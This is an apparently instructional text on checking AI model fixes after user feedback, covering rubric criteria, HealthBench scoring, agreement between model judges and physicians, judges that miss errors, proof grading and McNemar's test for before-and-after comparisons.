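Suppose the user with the tiled bathroom writes, "You can't divide by 12 here. And skip the steps next time, I just want the number." The developer first confirms the flaw independently. Converting both sides to feet before multiplying gives 50 square feet, so the user is right. The request to skip the steps is a matter of taste, so the developer leaves it out of the test.

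Next, the developer writes a criterion for what any good answer must do. The rubric criterion given earlier is suitable because it accepts either dividing by 144 or converting to feet before multiplying. "Does not divide by 12" would be a poor criterion, because an answer that divided by 100 would pass. A separate criterion can require the final answer to be 50 square feet, to catch arithmetic errors made after a correct conversion.

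A model could pass a single question by memorizing the answer, so the developer adds others:

| Question | Right answer | Likely wrong answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original floor, in square feet | 50 | 600 | Training |
| A floor of 8 by 12 nine-inch tiles, in square feet | 54 | 648 | Training |
| A carpet of 12 by 15 feet, in square yards | 20 | 60 | Test only |
| A box of 24 by 36 by 48 inches, in cubic feet | 24 | 3,456 | Test only |
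| Baseboard around the original floor, in feet | 30 | 2.5 | Test only |

The baseboard question checks for overcorrection. Dividing by 12 is right for a length, but training on the other questions might teach the model to divide by 144 every time.

The two training questions differ only in their numbers, while the test questions need other conversions. A random split would put near-copies of the training questions into the test, and a model could pass without learning how lengths, areas and volumes differ. People who write training examples shouldn't see the test questions. If the model fails the carpet question, the developer can write new training questions about yards but should keep the carpet question for testing.

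### A medical test written by physicians

A calculator is enough to grade the tile test, but medical advice seldom has a single right answer, so experts have to write down what a good answer contains. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

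Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points for the criteria met / total of the positive points.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked about a hemophilia patient who was still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure was falling. The answer recommended fluids but didn't tell the user to call for help.

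| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the total by 20 points, because the answer missed the reward and also received the penalty.

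Published descriptions differ on how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise them to 0. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, keep them and limit only the model's overall average to between 0 and 1. If a model gave two answers, one scoring 1 and the other about −0.12, its average would be 0.50 under the first rule and 0.44 under the second. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking which rule each one used.

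On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues cite scores of 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2. They also report 0.68 for a medical assistant that their own company sells, a claim that needs independent confirmation. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores don't show the best current performance.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models were outscoring the physicians. The newer models' answers met more of the criteria, but they weren't necessarily safer. A doctor's short reply can lose points for omitting details that the patient didn't need.

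### How well the graders agree

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.709 for the judge, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts. Agreement between the judge and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among physicians.

Matching physicians this well is a modest achievement, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa is a little below 0.4. In a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.51 between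 physicians.

Little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (the odds were 2.55 times as high), but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. Test writers can therefore prevent some disagreement by including details such as the patient's age and medicines, but probably not much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

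Random disagreements largely cancel out in an average over thousands of criteria but not in a single verdict, so one "met" from a model judge is weak evidence that a particular flaw is gone.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Some critics think the criteria are a bigger problem than the judges. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error into an otherwise unchanged answer and had the same judge score both versions. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. On HealthBench and two similar tests, the score often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of their judgments, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

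A rubric catches an error only if one of its criteria covers it. Farrow and colleagues showed this with pairs of correct and false medical answers, scored using detailed rubrics that a model had written with access to the facts. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer scored higher about 77% of the time. Without the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to about 47%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

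Adding criteria for known kinds of error improved detection, as did checking claims against retrieved sources, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Someone also has to think of an error before they can add a criterion for it. User complaints are valuable because they describe errors the rubric's authors didn't anticipate.

A criterion can also bundle several requirements together. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used a model to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a later test that uses clinicians' real chats. The model flagged 29.6% of the physician-written criteria for bundling. Another model flagged 11.4%, so the true share is uncertain.

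Their evidence on how bundling affects scores is stronger. When they split "at least one of the following" criteria into separate items and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points, because answers could earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change, so bundling matters more to a developer who needs a score above some threshold than to one choosing between models.

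Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing each requirement as a separate item, but this would be a mistake for the tile criterion. If "divides by 144" and "changes both lengths to feet" earned one point each, a perfect solution would get half marks, because it needs only one of these steps. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that whoever wrote a criterion may have intended "at least one of".

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench assigns criteria and points without explaining why one matters more than another or linking them to medical evidence. *GAPS* proposes a competing test with criteria drawn from clinical guidelines, so it stands to benefit from the objection. Recording a source beside each criterion would answer much of it. Hisada and colleagues did this when they adapted 79 conversations for Japan. A model proposed changes with Japanese sources, such as the local emergency number and blood-pressure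 guidelines, and physicians accepted, rewrote or rejected them. The adapted rubric ranked models similarly to a plain translation, but it reversed the verdict on 17.7% of the criteria that had changed, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone.

### When a judge prefers the answer with the error

In many evaluations, a model judge picks the better of two answers without using set criteria. In the 2026 study that used the vegan pasta example, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether such a judge detects when feedback has fixed a problem.

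The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, many about software or mathematics, and had another model insert four kinds of error. It swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. This produced 2,000 flawed answers. The researchers also used 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision had fixed the reported issue and, separately, which revision was better overall.

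In every case covered by the last column below, only the revision with feedback fixed the issue, so the judge should always have preferred it.

| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Constructed errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
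| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B on constructed errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the averages in its tables match the detailed results.

Feedback helped in every row, but a developer who relied on the judge's preferences would often have concluded the opposite. On real conversations, the judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's unfixed answer 62.8% of the time. Yet when the same inserted errors were the only difference, it preferred the original answer to the flawed copy at least 96% of the time. Revisions made without feedback also had more style changes, which seem to have distracted the judge.

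The judge may also have been unable to detect some of the errors. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time on problems that Gemini could fix without feedback, but 72.2% on problems where Gemini had needed the feedback itself. This is a serious limitation because people's feedback adds most on the latter problems.

Weaker feedback helped less. On a smaller sample of the constructed errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared feedback that gave the correction with feedback that only named the problem or only said the answer was wrong:

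| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

"Wrong" did not help with every kind of error. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on errors that swapped cause and effect from 84.8% to 79.6%.

The results on real conversations are much less certain than those on constructed errors. When people checked the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the issue, kappa was 0.81 for constructed errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The 215 cases behind the 34% figure come from those unreliable verdicts, so in some of them the judge may have preferred the better answer. In addition, "fixed" meant that the revision did what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken, which favors revisions written with the request in view. The 54.6%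 on constructed errors is firmer evidence of the same problem, and it is still poor for a choice between a fixed answer and an unfixed one.

This study involved no model training, so it doesn't show that training on such feedback works. But it gives developers good reason to ask the judge a narrower question. Style is less likely to mislead a judge who is asked "Does this answer convert the area correctly?" than one who is asked "Which answer is better?"

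### When to ask an expert

A narrow question helps little if the judge can't follow the reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should each lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts and 14 models graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

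The study measured agreement with a form of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, even when the model had a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached only 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% over a single grade. Three of the four models examined in detail gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, which means they were overlooking errors.

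A more elaborate method, in which a model writes an argument for each possible grade and then rates the arguments, raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. This method also needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which seldom exist outside competitions. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and experts is large.

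*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared model checkers with the referees of First Proof on 16 research mathematics proofs. The referees had agreed on these proofs, which contained 24 errors in all. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them separately. With both methods, about three-quarters of the errors it reported were real. Repeating the check on the blocks and keeping every error reported in any attempt raised the share found to 71%.

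Repeating a check also adds false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight checks will reject that proof.

A model judge can therefore do the routine grading when a criterion states a fact the judge can look for, such as an answer of 50 square feet. An expert should still write the criterion, confirm any flaw reported in specialized work, and decide whether a gap is serious. Experts should also check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including approvals, because a lenient judge's mistakes will mostly be answers it wrongly approved. If there is no reference solution and an error could hurt someone, as with advice about warfarin, an expert should grade the answers.

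### Comparing the model before and after training

After training, the developer needs to test the new model on the reported flaw, on similar flaws that the training didn't include, and on questions the old model answered correctly. If the new model solves the original tile problem but fails on the carpet and the box, it has probably memorized a procedure. If it solves all three but says the floor needs 2.5 feet of baseboard, it has overcorrected. The developer should also test unrelated subjects, because training on one kind of question can damage answers to others.

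Suppose the old and new models answer the same 300 held-out questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 180 | 22 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 58 |

Training fixed 40 answers and broke 22, for a net gain of 18. Accuracy rose from 202 out of 300 (67.3%) to 220 (73.3%).

To find out whether chance could explain the gain, the developer can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 62 answers that changed. If training made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 31 would be improvements. With *b* answers fixed and *c* broken, the statistic is

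(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 22)² / 62 = 5.2.

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). So the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 percentage points.

The test assumes the questions are independent. If the 300 are 30 versions of each of ten problems, learning one problem could fix 30 answers at once, and the p-value would be far too small. The developer can avoid this by counting all versions of a problem as one unit. Trying many training methods and reporting only the best also makes the p-value misleading, unless a fresh set of questions confirms the result.

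Some answers would change without any training, because models and judges both vary from one attempt to the next. At the 7.3% rate that Hisada and colleagues measured, regrading 300 verdicts would reverse about 22. Running the old model twice shows how many changes to expect from this variation alone. These random changes should go in both directions about equally, so on average they don't create a gain, but they can make a real gain harder to detect.

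Even a real improvement may not come from the feedback, as Liu and colleagues found with Mistral. The best check is to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of training on similar answers written without the feedback.

The developer should also read the 22 broken answers before releasing the new model. They are 11% of the answers that used to be right. McNemar's test gives every changed answer equal weight, but a new mistake about drug interactions could matter more than 40 corrected answers about floor area.

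### Testing the reviewers

These comparisons depend on verdicts from people or model judges, and those judges need testing too. Hidden test items like PRM800K's can do this, provided they include both correct and flawed solutions.

Farrow and colleagues' procedure is a good way to make the flawed items. It starts with a good answer and adds a single error. Software confirms that the rest of the text is unchanged, a model checks that the error is present and could matter, and clinicians review a sample. For reasoning, the error in some items should be a missing step, because a reviewer who catches every miscalculation may still overlook gaps. No reviewer should see both versions of an answer, since comparing them would reveal the error.

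Inserting an error into an answer doesn't always make the answer flawed. When people checked Don-Yehiya and colleagues' flawed answers, they confirmed 92% of the errors in the technical questions but only 59% of those in creative writing. A reviewer who correctly accepted an answer with an unconfirmed error would have appeared to miss a flaw. A test should also include some confirmed flaws from real complaints, since models make kinds of mistakes that differ from the inserted ones.

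The correct items need as much care as the flawed ones. Some should use an unusual but valid method, such as converting to feet first in the tile problem, to identify reviewers who reject anything unlike the reference solution. The flawed items should include a solution with a wrong step but a correct final answer, such as one that multiplies 10 by 6 to get 30 and still reaches 50 square feet, to identify reviewers who check only the final answer.

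A useful test of a reviewer needs more correct solutions than people tend to expect. Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms on 50 correct ones. The true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. If 5% of the solutions in ordinary work are flawed, only about 45% of the reports from a reviewer with that rate would be right. With no false alarms on 200 correct solutions, the rate is unlikely to be above 1.5%, and at least 76% of the reports would probably be right.

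Developers can give model judges the same test and compare their results directly with people's. They should repeat the test whenever the judge or its instructions change, and record the results for each kind of error. If the test shows that a reviewer misses deleted steps, someone needs to recheck the solutions that reviewer has approved, starting with any used in training.
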